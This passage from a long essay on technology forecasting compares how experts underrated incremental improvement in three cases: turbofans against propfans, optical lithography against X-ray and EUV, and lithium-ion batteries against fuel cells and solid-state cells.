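| 1981 | NASA: propfan flight tests in 1988, or 1986 if accelerated | GE flew one in 1986 and NASA in 1987 |
| 1985 | Boeing: 7J7 ready within 2,500 days | Boeing delayed it to 1993, then indefinitely |
| From 1985 | McDonnell Douglas: two propfan airliners in the early 1990s | The company ended the project in May 1989 |
| June 1987 | GE and its French partner Snecma: flight tests of a production engine in 1989 | The production engine never flew |

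NASA's engineering forecast was good. The forecasts that failed concerned products, and they depended on what airlines would buy and what fuel would cost.

### The turbofan keeps improving

The Energy Efficient Engine worked in the same way as earlier turbofans. More than half of its expected saving came from more efficient components, such as a fan with smaller gaps between the blade tips and the casing. The rest came about equally from a device that mixed the core's exhaust with the bypass air and from changes to the engine cycle, including a hotter core, higher pressure and a higher bypass ratio.

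The best bypass ratio also changed over time. In 1977 Pratt & Whitney, one of the two companies designing the engine, calculated that operating costs were lowest at a ratio of about 6 if the turbine drove the fan directly, and it chose 6.5. CFM International's LEAP engine, which entered service on the A320neo in 2016, also drives its fan directly but has a bypass ratio of about 11. The 1977 calculation was sensible for an engine with solid titanium fan blades, but lighter composite blades later made larger fans worthwhile.

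Engineers at the time also saw little promise in putting a gearbox inside a turbofan so that the fan could turn more slowly than its turbine. Pratt & Whitney estimated that gears would save 2.2% of fuel, or only 0.6% after adjusting for the greater technical risk. GE estimated that they would increase fuel use by 1.9%. Pratt & Whitney developed the idea anyway, and its geared PW1100G became the other engine on the A320neo. The company's Alan Epstein told FlightGlobal that the PW1100G's overall efficiency was almost 40%, compared with 10% for Frank Whittle's first jet engine, which ran in 1937. Epstein thought the same amount of improvement was still possible, but admitted he did not know how to achieve it.

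Data on whole aircraft show slower progress. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT, 2025) studied jets delivered between 1960 and 2024 and found that the average fuel new aircraft used to carry a tonne one kilometre fell by 43%. That is roughly 1% a year, including gains from better wings and lighter structures as well as better engines. The ICCT puts the gain from one generation to the next at about 15%. The A320 entered service in 1988 and the A320neo in 2016, so a 15% gain between them would average about 0.6% a year.

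### Testing the propfan against the moving target

The table puts these rates into the moving-target formula, with fuel use in place of cost. It starts from two savings over mid-1980s turbofans: the 20% from GE's ground tests, and the 30% that GE promised for the GE36, according to New Atlas' *GE ressurects the propfan aircraft engine, cutting fuel burn by 20%*. It assumes that the propfan would gain nothing from any improvement to the turbofan, which is the assumption least favorable to it.

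| Saving in 1985 | Left in 1992, turbofan improving 0.6% a year | Left in 1992, turbofan improving 1% a year | Left once turbofans are 15% better |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 17% | 14% | 6% |
| 30% | 27% | 25% | 18% |

In the seven years Boeing allowed itself, improvements to the turbofan would have cut the propfan's fuel advantage by only three to six percentage points. A propfan built to 1980s standards would still have used less fuel than a turbofan a generation later.

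The propfan would have shared many of the turbofan's gains. Hotter cores, better compressors and lighter airframes save fuel with either kind of engine. But higher bypass ratios save fuel by slowing the jet, which reduces the same waste that the propfan was designed to avoid. If half of the turbofan's 15% improvement came from shared advances, the propfan's 20% saving would shrink to 13% instead of 6%, and the 30% saving to 24%.

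The starting figures are questionable because GE had an engine to sell, and the 30% saving over "the popular turbofan engines of the day" may have been measured against engines that were already old. If the true advantage over the best turbofan of 1985 was only 10%, one generation of refinement would have eliminated it unless the same refinements also improved the propfan.

### Why the propfan was never sold

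Bowles and Dawson blame the fall in fuel prices, which they write that NASA's engineers never anticipated. GE didn't either. Bob Conboy, a GE market analyst, told Smithsonian magazine that the company had expected jet fuel to cost $2 to $2.20 a gallon by the mid-to-late 1980s. After Saudi Arabia increased its oil production, the price dropped to 85 cents.

In a rough calculation using NASA's figures, a trip that takes 100 gallons with an old turbofan takes 85 with a new turbofan and 65 with a propfan. The propfan saves 35 gallons compared with the old engine, worth $73.50 at $2.10 a gallon, but only 20 gallons compared with the new turbofan, worth $42. At 85 cents a gallon, those 20 gallons are worth $17. The improvement in turbofans therefore cuts the value of the propfan's saving by 43%, and the lower fuel price cuts the remainder by 60%. Readers of NASA's 1981 paper could have allowed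 for the improvement in turbofans, but not for the fall in fuel prices.

Propfans also cost more than the turbofans they were meant to replace, by up to 40% according to Airways. John Facey, who managed the turboprop programme at NASA headquarters, wrote in 1988 that the fuel saved would not cover the higher price of an all-new aircraft. This obstacle also depended on the price of fuel, since airlines might have accepted the same aircraft price if fuel had cost $2.10.

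Smithsonian magazine suggests that the biggest factor against the propfan may have been the unexpected success of older products. In 1981 the 737 was Boeing's weakest seller, and the company aimed to sell another 500 and then close the production line. It fitted the 737 with quieter CFM56 turbofans as a quick fix, and by the end of 1987 it had sold more than 1,000 of the new version. The CFM56, which GE made with Snecma, also won A320 orders after a rival engine ran into trouble. Brian Rowe, the head of GE's engine business, concluded that launching the propfan would mean "killing our own business". Turbofans were also becoming much more reliable, so a propfan that met the standards of a few years earlier was no longer good enough.

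Boeing expected little from an improved 737 and a great deal from the 7J7, and was wrong about both. This is the best evidence that refinement was underrated, and a comparison of fuel use leaves it out. But the figure of 500 was a sales target and the brochures were advertising, so they may not show what Boeing actually expected. Adam Brown, the chief planner at Airbus, believed that Boeing was exaggerating the 7J7's prospects to disrupt sales of the A320. When Boeing showed its figures to Reinhardt Abraham, the technical director of Lufthansa, he offered to buy 20 aircraft if the company would guarantee the figures, knowing that it couldn't.

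Noise probably hurt the propfan more indirectly than directly. The GE36's rear blades cut through the wake of the front ones, which is inherently noisy, although flight tests suggested that engineers could solve the problem. Boeing put the engines at the tail, partly to keep the noise out of the cabin. Airbus had concluded from its own studies that aircraft with tail-mounted engines were heavy, and that the new design would cost more to maintain.

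Passengers seem to have been less of an obstacle. In a survey of 4,069 United Airlines passengers, half said they would fly on a propfan and only 12% preferred a jet. The survey's designers encouraged this result by using the new word "prop-fan" instead of "turboprop" and sketching the propellers as circles without blades.

Certification was a risk because a propfan has no casing to catch a broken blade. Aviation Week reports that regulators and NASA were still testing fuselage shields in the 2010s. But no propfan airliner of the 1980s reached certification, so the rules could have contributed to the cancellation only by making companies expect further costs and delays.

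The aircraft programmes also had problems. A United manager recalled that the 7J7 was a 90-seat aircraft one week and a 180-seat one the next. Pratt & Whitney and its partner Allison fell far behind schedule with a rival propfan, while GE would not commit to production without 100 to 150 orders. In April 1987 another group of engine makers cancelled the SuperFan, a geared turbofan that airlines had already chosen for the Airbus A340. The SuperFan counts as a refinement under the definition used for the propfan's rivals, so unproven engines of any kind faced a difficult market in 1987.

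The propfan was probably cancelled mainly because fuel was cheap. Refinement of the turbofan was an important but secondary reason. In the calculation above, refinement accounts for about two-fifths of the lost value on a logarithmic scale, and the turbofan's growing reliability and sales add to that share. The largest forecasting error was about the oil market, and it would have hurt any expensive engine that saved fuel.

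Improvements to the turbofan better explain why manufacturers did not adopt the propfan later. Fuel prices rose again in the 2000s, and companies and governments resumed research on unducted engines. Yet when Airbus and Boeing needed more efficient narrow-body aircraft in 2010 and 2011, they chose new turbofans for the A320 and the 737. Those engines offered much of the fuel saving that had made the propfan attractive, without the expense of designing a new aircraft.

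### What turbofans gained from the propfan

GE made the GE36's blades from carbon-fibre composite because they had to be very light for the engine to survive if one broke off. It then used the blade technology in the GE90, a large turbofan that entered service on the Boeing 777 in 1995. The GE90's compressor was derived from the Energy Efficient Engine, so the GE90 drew on both the refinement and the breakthrough that NASA had supported in the 1970s.

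Bowles and Dawson add that engine makers reused the turboprop project's methods for reducing noise and keeping blades stable, as well as some of its gearbox designs. This complicates the comparison between the two technologies, because some of the turbofan's later progress came from work on the propfan. A forecaster who expected nothing useful from the propfan would have underestimated the turbofan too.

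### The open fan returns

CFM International announced a new unducted engine in June 2021 as part of its RISE programme. The engine, called an *open fan*, has one row of rotating blades at the front. Behind it, a row of non-rotating vanes straightens the air without the noise of a second spinning row. CFM International's *Open Fan advances toward flight test demonstration* (2026) sets a target of more than 20% better fuel burn than engines now in service. Aviation Week's *CFM RISE Open Fan Passes Conceptual Review Milestone* identifies the baseline as CFM's own LEAP engine.

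As in 1981, the headline figure combines the new fan with a better core. CFM is also developing a more compact core and hybrid-electric systems, and a new ducted engine could use similar technology. If such an engine burned 10% less fuel than the LEAP, the open fan's advantage over it would be about 11%, not 20%. Mohamed Ali of GE Aerospace argues that the industry cannot reach its climate target with "status quo incremental improvements in fuel efficiency". Whether the open fan is the way to reach it depends on that smaller margin and on whether airlines will pay for the new engine.

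Warwick, in *Nonprofit Calls For Stricter Fuel Burn Standard To Drive New Aircraft*, reports ICCT's finding that fuel-burn improvements have stagnated since 2020, largely because manufacturers plan no new narrow-body aircraft before the mid-2030s. For now this helps the open fan, because a delay does it little harm while turbofans are barely improving. But an aircraft maker that launches a new model can choose a new turbofan for it, and the open fan would then have to compete with years of accumulated improvements at once.

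CFM's test dates have slipped. In 2021 it hoped to begin testing a demonstrator by 2025, and ASDNews' *CFM International's RISE Program on Track* (2023) still gave the middle of the decade for both ground and flight tests. By July 2026 the company was promising only that the tests would take place "this decade". By then it had run about 500 test campaigns on parts and systems and completed preliminary design reviews of the fan blades, the vanes and the compact core. The planned entry into service is still about 2035, so the delays have used up much of the time between testing and production.

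Airbus is converting a former Malaysia Airlines A380 to carry the test engine (*Neuer Test-Airbus A380 erprobt Zukunftsantriebe*, 2026). This engine will use the core of an existing business-jet engine because the new core is still being designed (AirInsight, 2026). The flights could therefore show how well the open fan works, but they cannot confirm the full 20%. CFM says noise in wind-tunnel tests was about level with the LEAP's, which would remove one of the old objections.

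The programme is also helping the turbofan again. CFM has tested turbine parts developed for RISE in a LEAP engine while feeding dust into it, partly to learn how the parts could make today's engines last longer.

Airbus expects to decide on the A320neo's successor in 2030. Lars Wagner, who runs its airliner business, said in October 2026 that it would "probably not" offer both an open fan and a ducted engine, because each needs a different wing. AIN's *Assessing Airbus' Engine Options for Next-Gen Narrowbody Airliner* (2026) points out that no manufacturer other than CFM is developing an open fan for such an aircraft. If Airbus chose the open fan, it would therefore have to rely on CFM alone, but airlines want a choice of engines after years of trouble with those from both of the A320neo's suppliers.

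## Chip making: the repeatedly forecast end of optical lithography

The propfan's failure is a poor test of whether experts underrate refinement, because fuel prices mattered so much to it. Chip making is a better test. Since 1977 experts have repeatedly predicted the end of *optical lithography*, which uses light to print circuit patterns on silicon. They usually named the smallest size that light could print, and often a date. They based these limits on physics, but optical lithography kept printing features smaller than the limits allowed.

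### How light prints a circuit

A chipmaker coats a silicon wafer with *resist*, a film that reacts to light, and shines light through a patterned plate called a *mask*. A lens projects an image of the mask onto the wafer, usually at a quarter or a fifth of the mask's size. A chemical developer washes away the exposed resist, and the remaining resist protects the silicon beneath it during the next step, such as etching. The factory repeats this for each layer of the chip and lines up every new pattern with the ones below.

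Light spreads out as it passes through small openings, which blurs fine detail. The smallest feature that a machine can print is therefore

k₁ × wavelength / numerical aperture.

The *numerical aperture* measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus on the wafer. Fine patterns spread light over wide angles, so a lens with a larger aperture captures more of the detail. The factor k₁ covers everything else, including the resist, the mask and how tightly the factory controls its process.

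In 1978 the American company GCA began selling a stepper, a machine that exposes the wafer one small area at a time. It used light of 436 nanometres (nm) and a lens with an aperture of 0.28, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Reduction Projection Exposure System (Stepper)*. If k₁ was 0.8, its smallest feature was 0.8 × 436/0.28, or about 1,250 nm (1.25 micrometres). A much later machine from ASML, the Dutch company that now leads the market, prints features of 40 nm, according to the product page *TWINSCAN NXT:2000i*. That implies a k₁ of 0.28.

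| | GCA stepper, 1978 | Later ASML machine | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wavelength | 436 nm | 193 nm | 2.3 times |
| Numerical aperture | 0.28 | 1.35 | 4.8 times |
| k₁ | 0.8 | 0.28 | 2.9 times |
| Smallest feature | 1,250 nm | 40 nm | 31 times |

On a logarithmic scale, the larger aperture accounts for about 46% of the gain, the lower k₁ for 30% and the shorter wavelength for 24%. These shares assume a k₁ of 0.8 for the early machine. A value of 1 would raise the total gain to 39 times and give k₁ a larger share. Wavelength contributed least in either case, although the early forecasters thought it was the only thing left to improve.

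### Henderson's study

In *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, Rebecca Henderson (1994) investigated why those forecasters were wrong. She had collected the research costs and sales of every project to develop a lithography machine between 1962 and 1986. She also interviewed more than 100 people, including design engineers and marketing executives, and sent them her draft histories to correct. She then compared the limits experts had predicted with what the machines achieved.

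In 1977 experts assumed that k₁ was about 1 and that the aperture could not exceed about 0.167. With 436 nm light, the smallest feature would then be 2.6 micrometres. They thought that light below about 240 nm would be hard to use, which put the final limit at 1.44 micrometres, and they expected X-rays or electron beams to take over before 1990. (Henderson calls the 240 nm source the "i-line", a name that belongs to light of 365 nm. At 365 nm the limit would have been 2.2 micrometres.)

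The aperture limit of 0.167 came partly from *depth of focus*, the distance above and below the wafer's surface over which the image stays sharp. Henderson gives this as 0.5 × wavelength / aperture². Dividing it by the smallest feature, with k₁ equal to 1, leaves 0.5/aperture. Factories wanted a depth of focus three times the size of the smallest feature, because wafers are never perfectly flat or perfectly positioned. The aperture can therefore be at most 0.5/3, or 0.167.

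The 3 in this calculation was based on what factories could manage at the time, and factories later improved. By the early 1990s leading manufacturers could work with a depth of focus about equal to the smallest feature, so the same formula allowed an aperture of 0.5.

Lenses improved too. The dominant machines of the late 1970s formed their images with mirrors, whose aperture was very hard to raise above 0.167. Steppers used glass lenses, which did not have this restriction, and the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon quickly made them larger. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *g-line stepper* records that Nikon reached an aperture of 0.45 in 1987. That machine printed features of 0.75 micrometres, about half the supposed limit, with the old 436 nm light. Engineers at first regarded steppers as a stopgap until X-rays and electron beams were ready.

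Meanwhile, better resists, masks and process control lowered k₁ from about 1 to 0.8 in production and 0.5 in laboratories. Henderson concludes that experts had treated lens performance, user needs and the quality of complementary products as fixed. In her view, years of refining a single design had made these assumptions so familiar that people mistook current performance for a physical limit.

Henderson's calculations show convincingly that the assumptions were wrong. The evidence on why people held them is weaker, since she interviewed people about ten years after the first forecasts. Sources even disagree about the early limit. Hardin, a journalist at a photonics magazine, writes that people in the 1970s believed it was 1.25 micrometres, while other accounts put it at about 1. Henderson chose this technology because it had lasted unexpectedly long, so her study cannot show how often experts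 underrate an incumbent technology.

### The limits that followed

By 1994 experts had revised their estimate of the limit to about 0.2 micrometres. Henderson calculated that, at the rate of progress at the time, this implied that another technology would replace optical lithography in the most advanced chips within three to four years, but warned that such predictions had a poor record. In *On the dynamics of forecasting in technologically complex environments*, Henderson (1997) still described optical lithography as the tool of choice.

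In *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, Gordon Moore (1995) wrote that he had learned not to predict an insurmountable roadblock, but then predicted that conventional optics would get no further than 0.18 micrometres. He conceded that "some of us said this about the one micron level", but thought that this time the properties of materials would force a change. A few years later, the journalist Aaron Hand wrote that optical lithography "continues to outlive its obituaries" and expected it to last one or two more generations.

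Levinson (2002), who chaired the American lithography group for the chip industry's shared technology plan, made a more careful forecast in *The end of optical on the ITRS lithography roadmap*. He wrote that chipmakers would need to replace optical lithography for the 45 nm generation unless some invention significantly changed it.

| Forecast made | Expected limit of light | What light achieved |
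| --- | --- | --- |
| 1977 | 1.44 micrometres | 0.75 micrometres in 1987 |
| 1994 | About 0.2 micrometres | Below 0.1 micrometres by about 2002 |
| 1995 | 0.18 micrometres | Below 0.1 micrometres by about 2002 |
| 2002 | The generation before 45 nm, without a major invention | ASML announced a machine for the 45 nm generation in 2005 |

Chip making has the best-known improvement curve of any industry, so these errors are evidence against the idea that a visible trend keeps forecasters from underestimating incremental improvement. Moore's paper shows that line widths had shrunk at a nearly constant exponential rate for decades. But that trend predicts only how small features will be, not which machine will print them. It could even make the end of optical lithography seem closer, because anyone who believed in both the trend and a fixed limit for light could calculate when the trend would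 reach that limit.

### X-rays and electron beams

X-ray lithography used wavelengths of about 1 nm. Ordinary lenses cannot focus X-rays, so engineers held the mask a few tens of micrometres from the wafer and let it cast a shadow. The pattern on the mask therefore had to be as small as the pattern on the chip, whereas an optical mask could be five times coarser. The X-ray mask was also a thin, fragile membrane, because a thicker one would have absorbed too much radiation.

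The only source bright enough was a *synchrotron*, a ring in which magnets bend a beam of electrons so it gives off X-rays. In 1991 Physics Today's *Industry Gambles on Electron Synchrotrons for X-Ray Lithography* put the cost of a compact one at $20 million to $25 million. Each served about 20 exposure stations, so a factory could not add capacity one machine at a time.

Companies and governments spent heavily anyway. IBM's X-ray facility in New York State cost about $100 million, and Henderson puts the company's total investment in X-ray lithography at more than $1 billion. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was spending $32.5 million on a synchrotron at Brookhaven National Laboratory, and a consortium of 13 Japanese companies had a budget of $100 million, mostly from the government.

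X-ray lithography worked. In July 1989 IBM used it for all ten exposures of a simple working circuit with features of 0.5 micrometres. Engineers had designed the first X-ray machines for features two to three times as large, at 1 to 1.5 micrometres. But optical lithography had improved so much that, by Henderson's account, an X-ray machine in 1994 needed to print features of about 0.1 micrometres to replace it. A study that compared only predicted and actual resolution would find that forecasters had underrated both technologies. But X-ray lithography failed because of problems with its masks, its cost and its too-small advantage over optical lithography.

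IBM kept pursuing X-ray lithography. The Chip Insider's *IBM using 1X x-ray lithography* (1998) reports that the company was printing one critical layer of its PowerPC processors with X-rays. It describes the alignment between layers as marginal and includes a guess that most of the chips were faulty. Staff at IBM's facility, writing in Semiconductor Digest after five years of operation, still called X-rays "the best option for future manufacturing". In a conference speech reported by SemiWiki, William Siegle looked back on his career in lithography and blamed the effort's failure on the synchrotron, the full-size mask and, above all, the false assumption that light could not print features smaller than 0.25 micrometres.

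Companies could spend heavily on X-rays without expecting them to win. Clemens, Hill and colleagues visited 20 Japanese organisations for *X-Ray Lithography In Japan* (1991) and found that chipmakers expected optical lithography to last until the late 1990s. The chipmakers preferred it for the 256-megabit memory chip, three generations ahead, and thought that a switch to X-rays would probably come at 0.25 micrometres or less. They were developing every alternative at once and would switch only when they had to, so their X-ray programmes were largely insurance. Their forecasts were better than those Henderson criticises, though still too pessimistic about optical lithography.

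Electron-beam lithography needs no mask, because a steered beam draws the pattern directly on the resist. At least one company was using it for limited production by 1977. But it is slow. Levinson wrote that such machines processed only a few wafers an hour, while optical machines had already handled 30 to 50 in 1991. Smaller features slow it further, because a finer beam takes longer to cover the same area. The technology found a lasting use in making masks, which can be written slowly. Even so, Roll Call's *Darpa* (2011) described ultraviolet lithography as reaching the end of its commercial life and reported that DARPA was backing electron beams.

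### How light stayed in use

Some of the refinements that kept optical lithography in use were old ideas. In 1980 Marc Levenson and colleagues at IBM proposed the *phase-shift mask*, which delays the light passing through some openings by half a wavelength. Where light from neighbouring openings overlaps, peaks meet troughs and cancel out, leaving a sharp dark line. According to Physics Today, the idea received little attention for years. By 1991 the Japanese firms Oki and Hitachi had used it to make simple devices with features of 0.17 to 0.18 micrometres.

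Shorter wavelengths needed more sensitive resists. In a *chemically amplified* resist, light releases an acid that triggers many further reactions, so a weak exposure is enough. According to SemiWiki, IBM had this resist early but kept it secret until it realised that nobody would build the lithography machines it wanted while other chipmakers lacked a good resist to use with them.

Other gains came from outside the lithography machine. Software distorted the pattern on the mask so that the blurred image came out closer to the intended shape. Polishing made wafers flatter, which let factories tolerate a smaller depth of focus and therefore use a larger aperture. In an article by the journalist Hank Hogan from about 2002, Bob Sell of the glassmaker Corning said that chipmakers were using 248 nm light for a generation of chips that, five or six years earlier, nobody had thought it could print.

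Forecasters who expected optical lithography to keep improving could still be wrong about how. Burggraaf (1999), in *Optical lithography to 2000 and beyond*, expected it to survive by moving to a wavelength of 157 nm, and Hogan's sources expected the leading machines to use that wavelength by the end of 2005. But air absorbs light at 157 nm, so the machines needed an atmosphere almost free of oxygen and water. They also needed new lens materials, masks and resists.

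Engineers kept the 193 nm wavelength and put water between the lens and the wafer. Water has a refractive index of about 1.44 at this wavelength, so 193 nm light behaves in it like light of 134 nm. This *immersion* method also allows an aperture above 1, the maximum in air. *ASML Introduces the Industry's Highest NA Immersion Tool for Volume Chip Production* (2005) announced an increase in aperture from 0.93 to 1.2, which reduces the smallest feature by 22%. Switching to 157 nm light at the same aperture, a step the industry skipped, would have reduced it by 19%.

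Immersion supports Levinson's forecast, since it is a fair example of the invention he said would be necessary. But the line between refinement and breakthrough is unclear here. A chipmaker would reasonably have called immersion a refinement, because microscopists had used fluids in the same way for years and the laser, mask and projection method stayed the same.

Even with immersion at an aperture of 1.35, repeated lines cannot be closer together than half the wavelength divided by the aperture, or about 71 nm from one line to the next. Each line can be no narrower than about 36 nm, which corresponds to a k₁ of 0.25. In 2008 ASML was already offering a machine that could print 38 nm lines.

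Chipmakers got round this limit with *multiple patterning*. As SPIE's *FAB Expectations* explains, they split one dense pattern between two or more masks, each coarse enough to print, and combined the results on the wafer. Two exposures can double the density of lines, about as much as halving the wavelength would. But each additional mask is expensive and requires another pass through the machine, so the main limit on optical lithography became how much chipmakers were willing to pay.

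### Extreme ultraviolet arrives late

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography uses light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm. Glass and air absorb this light, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors for its optics and its mask. Each mirror reflects only about 70% of the light, so less than 3% is left after ten reflections. Engineers spent years building a source bright enough to make up for the loss.

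The industry consortium Sematech expected EUV to be first used in 2007. Tony Yen, its director of lithography, told Hogan that 2008 or 2009 was possible. Chipmakers began volume production with EUV in about 2019, so even Yen's later date was about a decade too early. In the meantime, they relied on immersion lithography and multiple patterning.

EUV kept an advantage despite those refinements. Its wavelength is 14 times shorter than 193 nm, but the first production machines had an aperture of only 0.33, against 1.35 for immersion. With the same k₁, EUV therefore prints features about 3.5 times smaller. Multiple patterning could match some of that gain, but each extra mask raised the cost. Ron Adner and Rahul Kapoor later used the history of lithography in a theory of how quickly new technologies replace old ones.

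Chipmakers adopted EUV for the finest layers and kept using older machines for the others. ASML's product page *TWINSCAN NXE:3600D* describes the machine, an EUV model for the 5 nm and 3 nm chip generations, as complementary to the company's immersion machines.

Experts disagree about whether EUV is a breakthrough. Goossens's *The amazing longevity of Moore's Law* treats it as the latest step in fifty years of improvements to wavelength, aperture and k₁. An EUV machine still projects a shrunken image of a mask onto resist, as a stepper did in 1978. Yen called EUV "more of a revolution" because it needed a new light source and new optics, masks and resists.

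The name of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography has also changed. In 1991 Physics Today described Bell Labs experiments that projected images with radiation of about 13 nm as X-ray lithography. By that definition, X-rays did eventually replace light for the finest layers. But most of the money for X-ray lithography in 1991 went to synchrotrons and shadow printing, which production EUV does not use, so EUV's success does little to vindicate those investments.

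EUV is best treated as a breakthrough when scoring forecasts, because the forecasters of 2002 named it as a replacement for optical lithography. They picked the right technology but underestimated how difficult it would be and how long optical lithography would last. Anyone who concluded from the earlier failures that 193 nm light would always be enough would have been right for about 17 years, but not after that.

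### The position in 2026

EUV is now the incumbent technology for the finest layers, and engineers are refining it as they refined its predecessor. The newest machines, called High NA, raise the numerical aperture from 0.33 to 0.55. With k₁ at about 0.32, this reduces the smallest feature from 13 nm to 8 nm.

Intel has used High NA machines to make some of its Core Ultra Series 3 processors, the first high-volume logic chips made with them, according to ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026). Intel can print the same layers with equal yields on the older EUV machines, so the product shows that High NA works in a factory but not that chipmakers need it yet. By September, Intel had processed more than a million wafers with High NA, including those for tests and research (ASML, 2026).

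Intel's next major process, 14A, should make more use of High NA EUV. *Intel completes acceptance testing of ASML's EXE:5200B high-NA EUV scanner* (van Gerven, 2025) gives 2027 as the planned date for early production. TrendForce earlier relayed a report that TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, would not use High NA for its own A14 process. *ASML, TSMC, And Samsung Team Up To Solve Next-Gen Chip Bottleneck* (Leong, 2026) later reported that TSMC and Samsung had committed to adopting it, though this does not necessarily mean that TSMC has changed its plans for A14.

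Huang (2026), in *High NA EUV chips near production, but economics will be the pacemaker*, counts ten systems in operation at four customers and three more on the way, and thinks adoption now depends mostly on cost. A High NA machine prints only half the usual area from a standard mask, so makers of large chips have to stitch two exposures together. Larger masks would solve this and raise productivity by 40%, but ASML is aiming to introduce them in 2033, according to TechSpot's *ASML targets 2033 for High-NA EUV with larger masks* (2026).

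Engineers are already exploring an aperture of 0.75. It is less clear whether the wavelength can get any shorter. Hutcheson (2026), in *Are there no more wavelengths?*, reports that people at the industry's main lithography conference were asking whether EUV was the last one. The start-up Substrate plans to use a shorter one, printing chips with X-rays from a particle accelerator. TechInsights' *Substrate X-Ray Lithography* describes this method as very similar to what IBM demonstrated in the early 1990s.

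## Batteries: fuel cells and new chemistries against lithium-ion

Batteries come closer than engines or chips to a paired test because there are forecasts for both the incumbent, lithium-ion, and its challengers. Around 2010 several groups published price forecasts for lithium-ion batteries. In the surrounding years carmakers and governments set dates and targets for the technologies they hoped would replace them. The challengers came late or not at all, while lithium-ion batteries became much cheaper than most forecasters expected.

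### Two ways to power an electric car

A lithium-ion cell has two electrodes, usually one of graphite and one, the *cathode*, made of a compound of lithium and other metals. As the cell discharges, lithium ions leave the graphite, cross a liquid called the *electrolyte* and enter the cathode. Electrons cannot cross the electrolyte, so they flow through an external circuit that powers the car's motor. Charging reverses both flows. A car's battery *pack* contains many of these cells, along with a casing, a cooling system and electronics.

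A hydrogen fuel cell makes electricity from fuel stored in a tank. A platinum catalyst splits the hydrogen into protons and electrons. The protons cross a thin membrane, the electrons pass through the motor, and both combine with oxygen from the air to form water. A fuel-cell car needs only a bigger tank to store more energy, while a battery car needs more cells. Filling the bigger tank still takes only minutes.

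Forecasters usually judge batteries by cost per kilowatt-hour (kWh) and energy density. Cost per kWh is the price of a battery divided by the energy it holds when full. A 60 kWh pack, enough to drive a car perhaps 350 km, costs $60,000 at $1,000 per kWh and $6,000 at $100. Energy density is the energy stored per kilogram or per litre. At 150 watt-hours per kilogram (Wh/kg), the same pack weighs 400 kg.

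### Fuel-cell cars

In March 1999 DaimlerChrysler showed a hydrogen-powered prototype and promised to have fuel-cell cars in production by 2004. Long-range battery cars looked hopeless at the time. *Determinants of lithium-ion battery technology cost decline* (Ziegler, Song and Trancik, 2021) gives an average price for lithium-ion cells in 2000 of about $990 per kWh in 2018 dollars. At that price, the cells for a 60 kWh pack would have cost almost $60,000.

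| Date | Promise, target or scenario | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1999 | DaimlerChrysler: fuel-cell cars in production by 2004 | Small test fleets |
| 2008 | National Research Council: at most 2 million on American roads by 2020 | Fewer than 10,000 |
| 2015 | Toyota: more than 30,000 sales a year from about 2020 | About 6,000 in 2021, its best year up to 2024 |

The 2 million figure was a ceiling, so the low outcome does not prove it wrong. The National Research Council's report two years later, *Transitions to Alternative Transportation Technologies* (2010), is more revealing. It reused the hydrogen scenario for plug-in hybrids, which have both a battery and a petrol engine, but shifted it three years earlier because batteries were closer to market. The committee ranked the two technologies correctly but greatly underestimated the gap between them.

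The fuel-cell cars worked. Toyota's Mirai, on sale from 2014, could travel about 500 km on a tank of hydrogen. But drivers had few places to refuel, and energy companies had little reason to build stations for so few cars. Making hydrogen from electricity and turning it back into electricity in the car also wastes more than half the energy. Engineers knew about both problems in 1999, so the carmakers had overrated fuel cells. The falling price of lithium-ion batteries then removed much of the reason for wanting fuel cells.

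Fuel-cell cars lost mainly to another challenger to petrol cars, the battery car, whose most expensive component was an improved version of the battery already used in laptops. A comparison between fuel cells and petrol engines, the incumbent in the car market, would miss this. McKerracher now jokes that Toyota can be counted on to call fuel-cell vehicles "just around the corner".

### Five times better at a fifth of the cost

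In 2012 the US Department of Energy set up the Joint Center for Energy Storage Research (JCESR) to develop a battery with five times the energy density at a fifth of the cost within five years. Its scientists worked only on chemistries other than lithium-ion, including magnesium batteries, whose ions carry two charges instead of lithium's one, and flow batteries, which store energy in tanks of liquid.

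George Crabtree, the centre's director, gave the 2012 price of grid batteries as $825 per kWh in a presentation to the department's advisers, *JCESR Scientific Progress and Technological Impact* (Crabtree, 2022). A fivefold reduction would bring that to $165. Lithium-ion cost $181 by 2018. Crabtree said energy storage had outgrown the original vision, and he credited lithium-ion with the fivefold reduction that his centre had sought from other chemistries.

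In his figures, lithium-ion fell from $825 to $181 in six years, or about 22% a year. At that rate, a battery that met JCESR's cost target exactly and on time, in 2017, would have been only 29% cheaper than lithium-ion, although the target was a saving of 80%. If it had arrived a year and a half late, it would have been no cheaper.

Higher energy density would still have made such a battery valuable, but nobody has met that half of the target. Good commercial lithium-ion cells now store about 250 Wh/kg, up from about 150 in 2010.

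The target was a goal rather than a forecast, and JCESR also produced 774 papers, four laboratory demonstrations and three start-ups. When the department renewed the centre in 2018, its leaders stopped pursuing a single all-purpose battery and turned to basic science. The best-known start-up, Form Energy, began with a sulphur-air battery and later developed an iron-air one. The iron-air battery is meant to supply the grid for days at a time, whereas Crabtree put the limit for lithium-ion at four to six hours, so the company avoids most direct competition with lithium-ion. Crabtree expected Form Energy's first project, in Minnesota, in 2023, but construction did not begin until August 2024.

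The department's Battery500 programme, which began in 2016, has the narrower aim of making a cell that stores 500 Wh/kg. Its researchers keep a nickel-rich lithium-ion cathode and replace the graphite with lithium metal. This saves a lot of weight, because holding 7 grams of lithium takes 72 grams of graphite. After five years they had a cell that stored 350 Wh/kg and lasted more than 600 charges, and they had also made cells that stored 400 and 450 Wh/kg. The 350 Wh/kg cell closes 40% of the gap between today's 250 Wh/kg and the goal.

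### Solid-state dates

A solid-state battery replaces the liquid electrolyte with a solid one, which should be safer and might allow a lithium-metal electrode. Companies have been announcing launch dates for solid-state batteries since the mid-2010s.

| Company | Announcement | Later events |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bosch | In 2015, production in as little as five years | Gave up cell development in 2018 |
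| Toyota | In 2017, on sale in the early 2020s | In 2023, moved the date to 2027–28 |
| Volkswagen | In 2018, a production line by 2025 | Its partner QuantumScape was still shipping test samples in 2025 |

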